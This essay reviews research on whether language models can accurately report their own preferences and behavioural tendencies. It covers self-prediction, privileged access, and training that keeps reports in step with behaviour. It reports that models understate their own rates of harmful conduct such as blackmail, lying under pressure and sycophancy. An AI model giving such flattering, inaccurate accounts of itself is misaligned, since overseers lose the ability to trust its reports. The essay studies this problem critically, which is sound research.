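The preferences in the main experiments belong to Macbeth, Bourne and other characters. The model might therefore learn that Bourne loves long hoses and use that fact both to choose for him and to answer questions about him, as a biographer could without knowing anything about their own mind.

Plunkett and colleagues used the characters to keep the 100 kinds of decision separate, and because developers train models to deny having preferences of their own. They have since run similar experiments without characters, in which the model makes its own choices, and found similar results. This answers most of the objection, because the model is no longer describing a character such as Bourne, although the researchers still instilled the preferences.

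A subtler problem is that the second experiment trained the model to report the weights the researchers had aimed for, not the ones they had fitted to its choices. Suppose they tried to give Macbeth a weight of −40 on the size of a condo, but the model, which expects people to like large condos, acts on −10. The training then rewards it for reporting −40. If it carries this habit over to other characters, it will report the weights it was trained to adopt instead of the ones it acts on.

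The researchers tested the reports against the weights fitted to the model's choices, so mistakes of this kind would have lowered the correlations they found. But the fitted weights largely agree with the weights the model was trained on, so a model that only recalls its training can still score well. Looking only at the attributes where the two sets disagree would help show which one the model is reporting. For condo size, a model that reports about −10 is describing its behaviour, while one that reports −40 is describing its training.

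Plunkett and colleagues raise a related explanation. Fine-tuning might both make the model choose as if hose reach had a weight of 60 and store something like the statement "I give hose reach a weight of 60." When asked, the model would retrieve the statement without using the process that makes its choices. They call this "cached self-knowledge". The report would be accurate, but it wouldn't be introspection because the choice process wouldn't have caused it. Morris and colleagues consider the same possibility in people, who may have accurate theories about themselves. They think it's unlikely to explain all of their results, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate.

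One proposed test for human subjects is to change how someone chooses in a way that nobody would predict, then check whether the person's report changes too. Training a model on choices that follow random trade-off weights makes this kind of change. But it doesn't settle whether the model's report depends on what drives its choices, because the same training can also teach it a stored statement about its trade-offs. To settle this, a test would have to change the choices without letting the model learn a new description of itself. Until someone runs such a test, it is also unclear whether a trained report would stay correct if the model's behaviour changed later.

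A user who wants to know what a model will choose may not care where the model's answer comes from. The source matters more for the claim by Plunkett and colleagues that models can describe their "internal processes". *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes their work more modestly, as a test of whether models can describe features of their own output distributions. That seems right to me, but only for what the experiments measured. The fitted weights summarize many choices between A and B, and quite different computations could produce the same choices.

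The human studies show that people can know which attributes mattered to them without knowing how they combined them to make a decision. Only about 40% of participants weighed up the attributes in the standard way, while the rest used shortcuts, such as counting the attributes on which an option was better. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly identified their overall method, compared with 17% expected by chance.

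Both models in the study are from 2024, and newer ones may do better or worse. Atkinson and colleagues have since repeated the first experiment on the open Qwen3 models, where accurate reports of the random weights appeared only at 32 billion parameters.

It also matters what the model is choosing between. Training is unlikely to distort a model's description of how it chooses a vacuum system, but developers may have trained it to give particular answers about privacy or the value of a life. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about people, who may not want to know, or admit, which social biases influence their choices. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between products isn't the most important thing models do, and say they are extending the method to more realistic decisions that matter for safety.

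The leak example could be one of them. An experimenter could train a model, using only examples of choices, to pay up to $150 per person warned at one company and up to $2,500 at another, and then ask it for the most it would pay in each case. If the model reported both limits correctly but was far off about the $400 it pays without this training, the experimenter would know that it can express a trade-off between people and money as a number. The error would then have to come from something else, such as what the model has learned to say about its values.

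## Is an accurate report self-knowledge or a good guess about AI systems in general?

A model can report its exchange rate correctly without self-knowledge if its choices are typical of AI assistants. If most assistants would pay about $400 to warn one person about the data leak, a model that has read a lot about them could give that figure as its own. The figure would be wrong if the model had unusual priorities, which is when a user most needs an accurate report.

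Plunkett and colleagues ruled out this kind of guessing by giving their models random preferences. Researchers can't do that for preferences a model already has, so they compare what the model says about itself with what someone else could say about it. If the model is more accurate, it has privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares such access to hunger, which you notice without observing your own behaviour.

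### Predicting oneself better than another model can

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made the first strong case that language models have such access. They asked models about properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts. For example, a question might ask for the second character of the model's response to "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would respond "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Asking for a property of the response prevents the model from simply completing the sentence. Some questions were closer to values, such as whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

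Without training, the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompts, without letting it reason first. They also fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of questions about the first model's behaviour. If a model learned about itself only from these examples, the second model should have predicted it just as well.

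| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training data wouldn't have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

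GPT-4o's self-predictions also partly followed a change in its behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained it to imitate 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it anything about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about its old behaviour should have matched the old behaviour more often.

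Binder and colleagues suggest that the models use self-simulation, in which a model internally works out what it would answer and then reports the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Those answers depend on long texts that a model can't work out before writing them.

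The advantage also disappeared for a behaviour that matters more in practice, abandoning an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions of whether it would do this were 74.5% accurate, and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were 76.5% accurate.

Self-simulation might well work for a single forced choice, such as whether to pay $1,500 to warn three people, because the answer is one letter. An exchange rate is harder because it summarises many choices. A model would have to simulate its choice at several costs and find the point where it stops paying. Binder and colleagues did not test anything like this.

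### Would a similar model do just as well?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model could predict its own behavior better than another model can just because the two models are different. Suppose GPT-4o predicts how Llama would complete "Near the summits of Mount". If GPT-4o would write "Everest", it may guess that Llama would too. When Llama makes the same kind of guess about itself, it's right. A third model that completes sentences much as Llama does would have the same advantage without any access to Llama.

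Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For pairs of sentences or words, they measured which one each model considered more probable, then asked it in words which was better. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should fit them better than they fit the probabilities of a near-identical model. The researchers found that a model's answers fitted the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but found no additional advantage for its own probabilities.

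The study's main statistical test can't detect perfect self-knowledge. If a model reported its own probabilities perfectly, its reports would match another model's probabilities exactly as well as its own probabilities do. The similarity between the two models would fully explain that match, so the test would detect no self-knowledge. But the model's reports would also have a correlation of 1 with its own probabilities. In the grammar experiment, no model's correlation exceeded 0.25, so none had the perfect self-knowledge that the test would miss.

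The two studies are compatible, because Song and colleagues tested models that hadn't been trained in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge before such training. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) says Song and colleagues' result is about smaller models, although they included a 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

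*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* gives an example of a report that only looks like self-knowledge. In its experiments, four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, was high or low. They nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

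### Asking models how they would behave

Users who ask a model how it would behave usually haven't trained it to answer such questions. Blandfort and Pawar tested models without this training on nine behavioural evaluations. One evaluation measures how often, in each subject, a model abandons correct exam answers when told firmly that they are wrong. Others test whether it lies under pressure, breaks an airline's rules for a persistent customer or resorts to blackmail.

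Blandfort and Pawar tested twelve model setups: six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off. Each model predicted how often it would behave a certain way in many conditions, such as how often it would give in on law questions and on physics questions. The predictions were then correlated with the measured rates. Predictions that are uniformly too high or too low don't affect this score, and a model that predicts the same rate everywhere scores zero.

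They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and tested how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the model. The table shows the average correlations.

| What the answering model sees | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
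| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the test questions helped, but asking the model about itself didn't. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance, so the answers to the two questions predict behaviour about equally well.

The 0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes some of the random error in a single model's answers, so it isn't quite fair evidence that other models can describe a model better than it can describe itself. A fairer test checks whose behaviour a single model's answers fit. Those answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

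Generic answers can do this well because models behave alike. The average measured behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.53, without using any self-reports. But Blandfort and Pawar estimate that while only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in exam accuracy is specific to a model, about 97% is in how often it breaks the airline's rules. Models may therefore fail to report anything distinctive about their exam accuracy because there is almost nothing distinctive to report. They have much more to report in the airline test, but they see only the start of a long conversation, so they may fail partly because they can't foresee how it will go.

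Giving models a record of their own measured rates in other conditions didn't reveal privileged access either. Their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions of their behaviour from the same records reached 0.28. Claude Sonnet 4 may be better at reading records, so the researchers also had six models read one another's records. On average, the models predicted no better from their own record (0.24) than from another model's (0.25).

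Models' predictions of their own choices may contain some model-specific information. When the models could see the test questions, their predictions added a little to what the other models' average behaviour could predict (partial correlation 0.12). But reading the questions carefully could produce this result without any self-knowledge.

When models were asked to predict how a named model would do on the exam questions, their answers correlated more strongly with their own accuracy (0.28) than with the named model's (0.21). This hints at self-simulation, since a model that reads a question may start to solve it, and its own attempt would then affect its prediction for any model. But these correlations come from the data that the researchers used to develop their methods, and the self-prediction advantage they had seen on exam questions shrank from 0.17 to 0.03 in the final test.

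Blandfort and Pawar attribute the difference from the earlier positive result to what the models have to predict. A model computes its answer to a single prompt when it reads that prompt, so training can teach it to report a property of the answer, but its tendency across hundreds of situations isn't present in any one computation. They also point out that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for tracking its own tendencies, while the training text contains many descriptions of AI assistants. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. If correct, it would also be a reason to doubt the exchange rates that models state, since those summarise many choices too.

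### Do frontier models know themselves better?

On the four evaluations that allow a fair comparison, frontier models' reports from a description alone were only 0.02 more accurate than those of smaller models. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so the data are compatible with either a substantial improvement or a decline. Blandfort and Pawar call this a null result rather than evidence that the two groups are equal.

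In a second analysis, more capable models, as measured by exam accuracy, tended to report their own behaviour more accurately. The correlation was 0.48, which could still be chance with only twelve entries. The effect of reasoning is better evidence about what kind of knowledge improves. When reasoning made a frontier model better at predicting itself from the test questions, it also made the model better at predicting AI agents in general.

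### A flattering shift

Models predict different rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their predictions for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they saw the test questions. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, their predictions from a description were 7 points higher for themselves.

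Part of the reason may be that the word "you" changes how models understand the question. In a follow-up experiment, Blandfort and Pawar changed only whether the final question was about the model or a typical assistant. The models answered exactly 0 in 72% of cases when asked about themselves and in 49% when asked about a typical assistant. A zero often seems to mean "I would not do that" as a policy, rather than to predict how often it would happen. The medical study had a similar problem, since models said what the costs of errors should be.

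Models' predictions about themselves aren't always less accurate than their predictions about AI agents in general. When models predicted from a description how often they would pick a wrong exam answer to gain points, they were only 2 points too low on average, while their predictions for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, asking about AI agents in general reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7, because more overestimates cancelled out underestimates. Regardless of direction, those answers were off by 27 points on average, compared with 25 when models were asked about themselves. The researchers added the comparison between the two questions after seeing the test results, so other studies should check it.

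A similar bias toward flattering answers could affect stated exchange rates. For example, a model might report that it would spend $1,000 to warn one person when its choices imply $400. The medical models also reported giving missed illnesses more relative weight than their diagnoses implied, which may sound more caring. But nobody asked them about AI systems in general, so we can't tell whether this bias contributed.

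### The same controls for an exchange rate

None of these tests measured exchange rates. A model could correctly report how often it gives in to users and still be unable to report how much accuracy it gives up for their approval. In their closest test, Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model would put one value ahead of another, such as when honesty conflicts with loyalty. This is still a frequency, and the answers correlated with behaviour at only 0.09.

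Their controls would be easy to adapt, though. Suppose model A's choices in the leak example imply $400 per person and model B's imply $900. Both models say they would pay up to $600. Each is off by a factor of only 1.5, which looks fairly accurate, but their identical answers are no evidence that either model knows how it differs from the other.

Now suppose that A's answer is $450 and B's is $800. Each answer differs by a factor of about 1.1 from the value implied by that model's own choices, and by a factor of 2 from the value implied by the other model's choices. Self-knowledge should produce this pattern, but two models aren't enough to establish self-knowledge, because random answers would be in the right order half the time. An experimenter would need many models, or many pairs of goods on which a few models differ.

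The experimenter should also ask both models how much AI assistants in general would pay. If A answers $600 to that question and $450 about itself, it is distinguishing itself from the average. If it answers $450 to both, the result is harder to interpret, because A may have imagined making the choice itself and assumed that other assistants would do the same. Its answer about assistants in general would then contain information about A. The experimenter should therefore compare each answer with every model's choices, as well as comparing the two answers with each other.

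B could also base its report on public information. If its developer has published instructions for B to put people's safety far above cost, B could use them to state a high rate. An outside model that knows B's name could do the same, so the experimenter should ask one to estimate B's rate.

### Predicting a verdict on a moral dilemma

*Me, Myself, and π* brings the question closer to moral trade-offs by testing a model on ethical dilemmas. The researchers let the model reason about each dilemma ten times and average the probabilities it gives to the two actions. They then score the model's forecast, made without reasoning, against this average. For comparison, they also ask the model to answer the dilemma immediately, and they call this its "gut" answer.

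A model could predict its verdicts well by reporting its gut answer and assuming that reasoning won't change it. But GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer than its gut answers to the verdicts it reached after reasoning. The paper concludes that models have access to what they will decide later.

But the model could also have improved by being less confident. The study scores predictions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose that after reasoning the model chooses the first action 60% of the time, and that its gut answer puts 95% on that action. The gut answer scores 0.56, where 0 is perfect. A prediction of 50% scores 0.02, and a model could give that prediction for every dilemma without any self-knowledge. Comparing the model's predictions with a constant 50% would show how much of the improvement comes from lower confidence.

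The study also tested whether models predict themselves better than other models predict them. On average they did, without special training (p = 0.021). This is some evidence of privileged access, but the average combines the dilemmas with three other tasks, such as predicting a particular word in one's next response, and the advantage could come mainly from those tasks. The comparison also doesn't control for how similar the models are, so Song and colleagues' objection applies here too.

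It is unclear how much a shared theory of AI assistants would help with these dilemmas. The researchers kept only dilemmas on which three judge models gave clearly different probabilities, which should make generic guesses less accurate. Yet when they compared the text of different models' responses, the dilemmas produced the most similar pairs of all four tasks, with an average similarity of 0.94 for the closest pair. This doesn't show that the models made the same choices, because similarly worded responses can reach opposite verdicts. Comparing the verdicts directly would be more useful.

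### Two conditions for introspection

A model may not be introspecting even if it predicts its own behavior better than any other model can. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense must meet two conditions. The report must depend on privileged access, so it can't be something anyone could work out from the prompt. It must also come from second-order computation, meaning that the model represents its own internal states and uses that representation to produce the report.

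A test of self-knowledge can easily fail to require privileged access. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had models read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and labeled each sentence according to the models' internal activity. The models could then learn from examples to predict the labels of new sentences, which seemed to show that they could monitor that activity. But one set of labels largely followed whether a sentence described something wrong, which any reader can judge. When Singh and colleagues used labels that did not follow the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than if they had always guessed the more common label.

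The condition of second-order computation is harder to test, because all of a model's answers depend on its internal states. When a model labels a restaurant review as negative, it uses internal representations of the review, but this would not count as introspection. Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with computer programs. Most programs only use the values in their memory, while some can also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

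Self-simulation gives a model privileged access without second-order computation. A model that works out "Fuji" and then finds its second letter is using its own answer, which another model might not produce, but it doesn't need to represent how it arrived at that answer. Similarly, a model could simulate being offered the warning at $1,000, $1,200 and $1,500, find where it would stop paying, and report an accurate exchange rate.

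Singh and colleagues say the experiments that used random weights had strong controls against guessing from the prompt, so the reports in those experiments seem to meet the first condition. But they note, as Plunkett and colleagues do, that the models may only be retrieving stored facts about their preferences, which wouldn't meet the second condition.

For someone who only wants to know a model's exchange rate, privileged access matters more than the second condition, because if the model lacks that access, another model could answer equally well. The second condition matters for the stronger claim that a model observes its own decision process. According to Singh and colleagues, accuracy alone can't establish that claim, because simpler computations can produce the same reports. Researchers would need experiments in which self-observation and the simpler computations would produce different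 reports, along with evidence from inside the model.

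## Does training keep a model's reports true when its behaviour changes?

Suppose a model's choices in the leak example imply $400 per person, but the model says $1,000 when asked. Its developer fine-tunes it on examples in which the correct answer is $400. This training changes parameters that the model also uses to choose, so its choices may shift too. If they now imply $600 per person, the answer it was trained to give is wrong, because $400 describes the model before the training.

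Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Would this change your answer?* that training labels become outdated in this way whenever a model's behaviour drifts. Plunkett and colleagues' training on correct weight reports carries the same risk.

The developer can measure the choices again and retrain the model to report the new figure, but this training can shift the choices too. Suppose the original model's choices imply a rate of $400 per person. The developer restarts from that model each time, and every extra dollar in the figure it learns to report raises the rate its choices imply by 50 cents. Training on $400 produces choices at $600, training on $600 produces choices at $700, and with further rounds the reported and implied rates converge at $800. The report is then correct, but the model pays twice as much per person as it did originally.

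### Training models on their own record

Blandfort and Pawar ran one round of such training on four models. They wanted a behaviour that the models couldn't guess from general knowledge of AI assistants, and chose a bias towards answering "yes". If a model endorses risky plans 70% of the time when "yes" means endorsing them, but 50% of the time when "no" does, its bias is 20 percentage points. They measured this bias in 151 categories of question and found that it hardly correlated between models.

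Each training example showed the model a few questions from one category and asked how many of 100 similar questions it would answer "yes" to. The correct answer was the model's own measured rate, such as 83. Blandfort and Pawar then tested the models on 40 categories left out of the training, and measured the models' behaviour again. The table gives the correlations between predicted and measured bias.

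| Model | Before training | After training, with current behaviour | After training, with original behaviour | Shift in the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

Training made all four models better at predicting their own behaviour, but it also changed that behaviour. Qwen's predictions fit its original behaviour better than its current behaviour, as you would expect if its reports were out of date. Blandfort and Pawar say that the predictions of Llama, whose behaviour changed most, also partly describe its original behaviour. That's hard to reconcile with their figures, which show Llama's predictions fitting its current behaviour better, so I wouldn't count Llama as evidence either way.

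The correlation between a model's reported and actual exchange rates can also fail to show that the reports are out of date, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If training raised all of the model's actual exchange rates by half and its reports didn't change, the correlation wouldn't fall.

The gains were mostly confined to the kind of question in the training data. On DiscrimEval, which measures how a person's demographic details affect a model's decisions, all four models' self-reports improved. But three of the models had also become more like other models, which makes their behaviour easier for anyone to predict. Gemma's correlation rose by 0.41, for example, but predictions based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.12. Blandfort and Pawar therefore count the remaining 0.29 as Gemma's gain in self-knowledge. The other three models gained between 0.07 and 0.14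 by this measure.

Models' reports of how often they give in when a user pushes back did not improve in the same way. DeepSeek's correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.29, but Llama's fell from 0.00 to −0.24 and Gemma's from −0.11 to −0.34. Predictions made from the exact test questions were just as erratic. On a test of whether models misuse tools under pressure, Gemma's correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.72, while Llama's fell from 0.51 to −0.13.

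Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on 30,000 questions about their own next response, such as what its second word would be. Llama's accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 46% to 74%, and Gemma's from 53% to 65%. But Llama's reports of how often it behaves in certain ways barely improved, with an average correlation of 0.18 before training and 0.19 after. A model can apparently learn to predict what it will say next without learning much about its general tendencies.

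This fits their view that no single computation contains a rate across many prompts. If so, training could only teach the model to memorise the rate as a fact, such as "83 for questions like these".

They propose testing this idea by asking the model about each question separately and averaging its answers. If combining many cases is the hard part, the average should be more accurate than a single estimate of the rate. The same method would suit exchange rates. An experimenter could ask the model whether it would pay $900, $1,200 or $1,500 to warn three people, then calculate the rate from its predictions instead of asking the model for it directly.

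### Holding behaviour in place

A model's reports can stay accurate when its behaviour changes. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models on explanations of their earlier behaviour and found that the models often explained their current behaviour better than their earlier behaviour.

The explanations describe how a model's answer would change if a particular cue were removed from the prompt. In one task, the model answers an exam question with a cue such as "Hint: A". In another, it judges whether the writer of a Reddit post behaved badly, and the cue is an instruction that introduces the story. The third task is about refusals, and the cue describes the user's role, such as a teacher preparing health materials.

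The researchers first have the original model answer each question with and without the cue. If it answers A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. They then fine-tune the model on these explanations while penalising changes in its ordinary answers. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(e\mid q)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x)\right)\right]$$

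Here $q$ is the question about the cue and $e$ is the explanation that was correct for the original model. The first term gets smaller as the model becomes more likely to give that explanation. The second term is the penalty, which grows as the probabilities that the original model ($p_0$) and the current model ($p$) give to each answer $y$ to an ordinary prompt $x$ move apart. $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

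After training, the researchers have the model answer the questions again with and without the cue. Suppose it now answers B either way. The correct explanation is now "the answer would stay B", but the training data still contains the old explanation. The researchers then check which explanation the model gives.

The penalty reduced the drift without stopping it. In the exam task, Qwen3-8B gave the same pair of answers as before to about 80% of the questions. Its explanations were correct for its current behaviour 88% of the time and for its original behaviour 79% of the time. These figures are close because the same explanation is usually correct for both. When the correct explanations differed, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour in 79% of cases in the exam task, 82% in the Reddit task and 63% in the refusal task.

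When the researchers removed the penalty, the effect reversed, and the explanations fit the original model better. With the penalty, the pattern from the exam task also appeared in four other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the new behaviour was just easier to explain by training a fresh copy of the original model on the first model's new behaviour and the matching explanations. The copy explained the first model's behaviour correctly in 79% of cases, compared with 88% for the first model itself. The first model therefore seems to have an advantage in explaining its own behaviour.

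### A link between answers and explanations

Guo and colleagues used activation patching to look for the source of this advantage. They took pairs of exam prompts with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to only one of them. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced its activations at one layer and one position in the text with those from the other prompt, and measured how far its answer moved towards the answer it gave to the other prompt. They then made the same replacement while the model was explaining the hint's effect, and measured how far the explanation moved.

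If a model's explanations draw on the processing behind its answers, replacements that strongly affect one should strongly affect the other. Across positions, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.527 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original model. All three models read the same exam questions, so the questions can't explain why the correlation was so much higher in the model trained with the penalty.

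This result concerns the answer the model gives when it sees the hint. A correct explanation also has to include the answer the model would give without the hint, and the evidence for a link there is weaker. The effects were correlated when Guo and colleagues copied activations from a prompt where removing the hint mattered into one where it didn't, but not when they copied in the opposite direction. They can't explain the difference, and they note that this measurement is noisier because they had to patch text that the two prompts don't share.

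### When do explanations follow behaviour?

The explanations began to favour current behaviour at a penalty strength $\lambda$ of only about 0.005, compared with 1 in the main experiments. At around 0.005, the model's behaviour also began to stay much closer to the original.

Guo and colleagues suspect that a model's explanations change along with its behaviour when most of the training labels remain correct for the model as it changes. They tested this by writing new labels at every step and making a fixed share of them wrong. When at least 70% were correct, the model explained its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. When 60% or fewer were correct, its explanations came to match neither well.

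That threshold can't be a general rule. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen on explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour while the penalty kept Qwen's behaviour close to what it was before training. Only 53% of Llama's explanations were also correct for the original Qwen. After training, Qwen's explanations still fit its own current behaviour best, although their accuracy dropped from 88% to 69%. The threshold also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Guo and colleagues found the threshold at a higher learning rate because wrong labels did little damage at their usual one.

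Two of their own results count against the hypothesis. Raising the learning rate made Qwen drift further from the behaviour its labels described, so under the hypothesis its explanations should have followed its current behaviour less. Instead, they matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour by a wider margin. The explanations became less accurate overall, though, so a wider margin doesn't mean a more useful report.

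The other result involves LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. LoRA caused less drift than full fine-tuning, which should have helped explanations favour current behaviour, but they didn't at ranks of 80 or below. The effect appeared at rank 96 and grew at higher ranks. Something besides the accuracy of the labels must matter, and Guo and colleagues say their account is incomplete.

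### Did the explanations follow, or did the behaviour?

A model's explanations could also come to match its behaviour because the behaviour changes to fit them. For example, a model that learns to say "the hint makes no difference" might start ignoring hints, which would make its explanation true.

Guo and colleagues combined the explanation training with other training to test whether a model's explanations can reflect changes in behaviour that the other training causes. In one case, they taught a model answers to questions about an invented science, with terms such as "pseudoalloy microphases", but gave it no explanations for these questions. The model still correctly explained how a hint affected its answers to them 90.5% of the time, and 79.8% of the time on invented questions it had never seen. A model with the explanation training but no invented science could explain the first model's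 behaviour only at the level of chance. The first model's explanations must therefore have reflected what it learned from the separate training in this case.

The researchers also used more realistic training data, including ordinary chats, web text, blunt refusals and warmly worded replies that make models more sycophantic. In all four combinations they tried, the models' explanations fit their current behaviour better than their original behaviour. So after each round of training, a developer could check for side effects by asking the model how it behaves, without writing new explanations every time.

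The method has been shown to work only within one kind of task, because each model was trained and tested on the same kind of cue. It also needs examples in which the model's behaviour varies. If a model pays to warn people at every cost in the training data, the correct explanation is always "I would still pay", and the model can learn to repeat that without learning to report the cost at which it would stop paying. A training set for exchange rates would need many costs above and below the break-even point.

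### Why the two studies differ

Guo and colleagues include the whole prompt in their question, so a model can work out how it would answer with and without the cue. Blandfort and Pawar ask the model for a rate across many questions but show it only a few of them. On this reading the two studies' results are consistent, because Blandfort and Pawar also found that models easily learn to predict single responses.

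But the studies differ in other ways that could matter just as much. Blandfort and Pawar trained their models with LoRA and don't describe a penalty on changed behaviour. Their test of transfer was also harder. Guo and colleagues never tested whether training on exam hints helps a model explain its refusals, so their method might fail that test too. To isolate the effect of asking about single cases rather than rates, someone would have to train the same model on both, with the same penalty.

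Work by Karvonen and colleagues makes one of these explanations less likely. They trained models to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, using tens of thousands of examples, mostly from real conversations. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

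Training on such varied cases carried over to other tasks. Before training, Qwen3-8B always reported that a user's opinion about a Reddit post had changed its verdict. Afterwards, it reported this in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't. The narrow transfer that Blandfort and Pawar found therefore doesn't apply to all training of this kind.

Better predictions didn't require privileged access, though. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama on the same records of Qwen's behaviour, Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself. The same was true with the roles reversed. They also tried a penalty that kept Qwen's behaviour almost unchanged, which can keep the training labels correct, but this didn't make Qwen's predictions more accurate.

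For exchange rates, these results favour questions about particular choices. "How much would you pay per person?" asks for a summary, as Blandfort and Pawar's question did. "Would you still pay $1,500 if the leak affected two people instead of three?" is much closer to what Guo and colleagues asked. Neither study tested this, but if training shifted the model's choices from $400 to $600 per person, its answers to a series of such questions might shift too, even if its stated rate stayed at $400.

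### Which side closed the gap?

A stated rate can come to match a model's choices because the report changed, because the choices changed, or both. Suppose again that a model says $1,000 and its choices imply $400. Training could lead to any of these results:

| Stated rate after training | Choice-implied rate after training | What the training did |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | $400 | corrected the report |
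| $1,000 | $1,000 | moved the choices to fit the report |
| $600 | $600 | moved both |
| $400 | $600 | taught a report that is now out of date |

A developer who checks the report only against the choices measured before training will accept the outdated report. Checking it only against the new choices reveals the outdated report but doesn't distinguish the other three results. The developer can tell all four apart only by measuring the choices both before and after training.

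Which result is best depends on the purpose of the training. If a developer wants to find out how the model trades people against money, training that moves the choices to $1,000 changes the trade-off the developer was trying to measure. A company that thinks $1,000 is the right value would welcome that change. *Mind the Gap* tried to move choices in this direction without training, by giving models their own rankings, and mostly failed.

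The second measurement is still needed when training penalises changes in behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues' penalty kept the average divergence between the old and new models at 0.03, which they compare to the effect of storing a model's parameters less precisely. But the divergence can be larger on the few words that decide a close choice. Even a divergence of 0.03 on the deciding word could raise the chance of paying $1,500 to warn three people from 35% to about 47%. If that increase came entirely from a higher weight on people, the rate would rise from $400 to about $480 per person.

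Small changes are also hard to detect. A shift to $600 per person would mean the model paid the $1,500 about 65% of the time instead of 35%, and a few dozen answers before and after training would probably be enough to detect the difference. A shift to $440 would raise the figure only to 41%. The experimenter would then need about 600 answers before training and 600 after for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

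*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also reports that large samples are needed to measure changes in how models refuse harmful requests or accept oversight. Most of the measurement noise came from randomness in the models' answers rather than from the AI system that scored them, so asking more questions helped more than a better scorer would have.

The experimenter should also measure choices with and without reasoning. The same study deliberately caused drift by training models on harmful examples that contained no reasoning, and letting the models reason for a few hundred tokens hid most of that drift. In the leak example, a model might still pay $400 per person when it reasons first, but $600 when it chooses immediately.

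## Do the report and the choice come from the same computation?

A model that correctly reports preferences it learned from examples may only be repeating a stored statement about them. Its answers would look just like those of a model whose report depends on the computation that produces its choices.

In *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe this as a general problem for introspection experiments. When a researcher changes something inside a model and its reports change to match, the intervention may have changed the reports by a separate route. Morris and Plunkett compare this to a person who has read that most people use a certain mental shortcut and correctly says that they use it too, without having noticed themselves doing so. Reports based on such knowledge may be wrong in situations that training never covered.

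To tell the two cases apart, Atkinson and colleagues tested whether the internal parameters that shape a model's choices also shape its reports.

### Accurate choices come before accurate reports

They repeated the random-weights experiment on five open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They trained LoRA adapters, which are added parameters, in every layer. As before, the models saw only the choices made by 100 characters.

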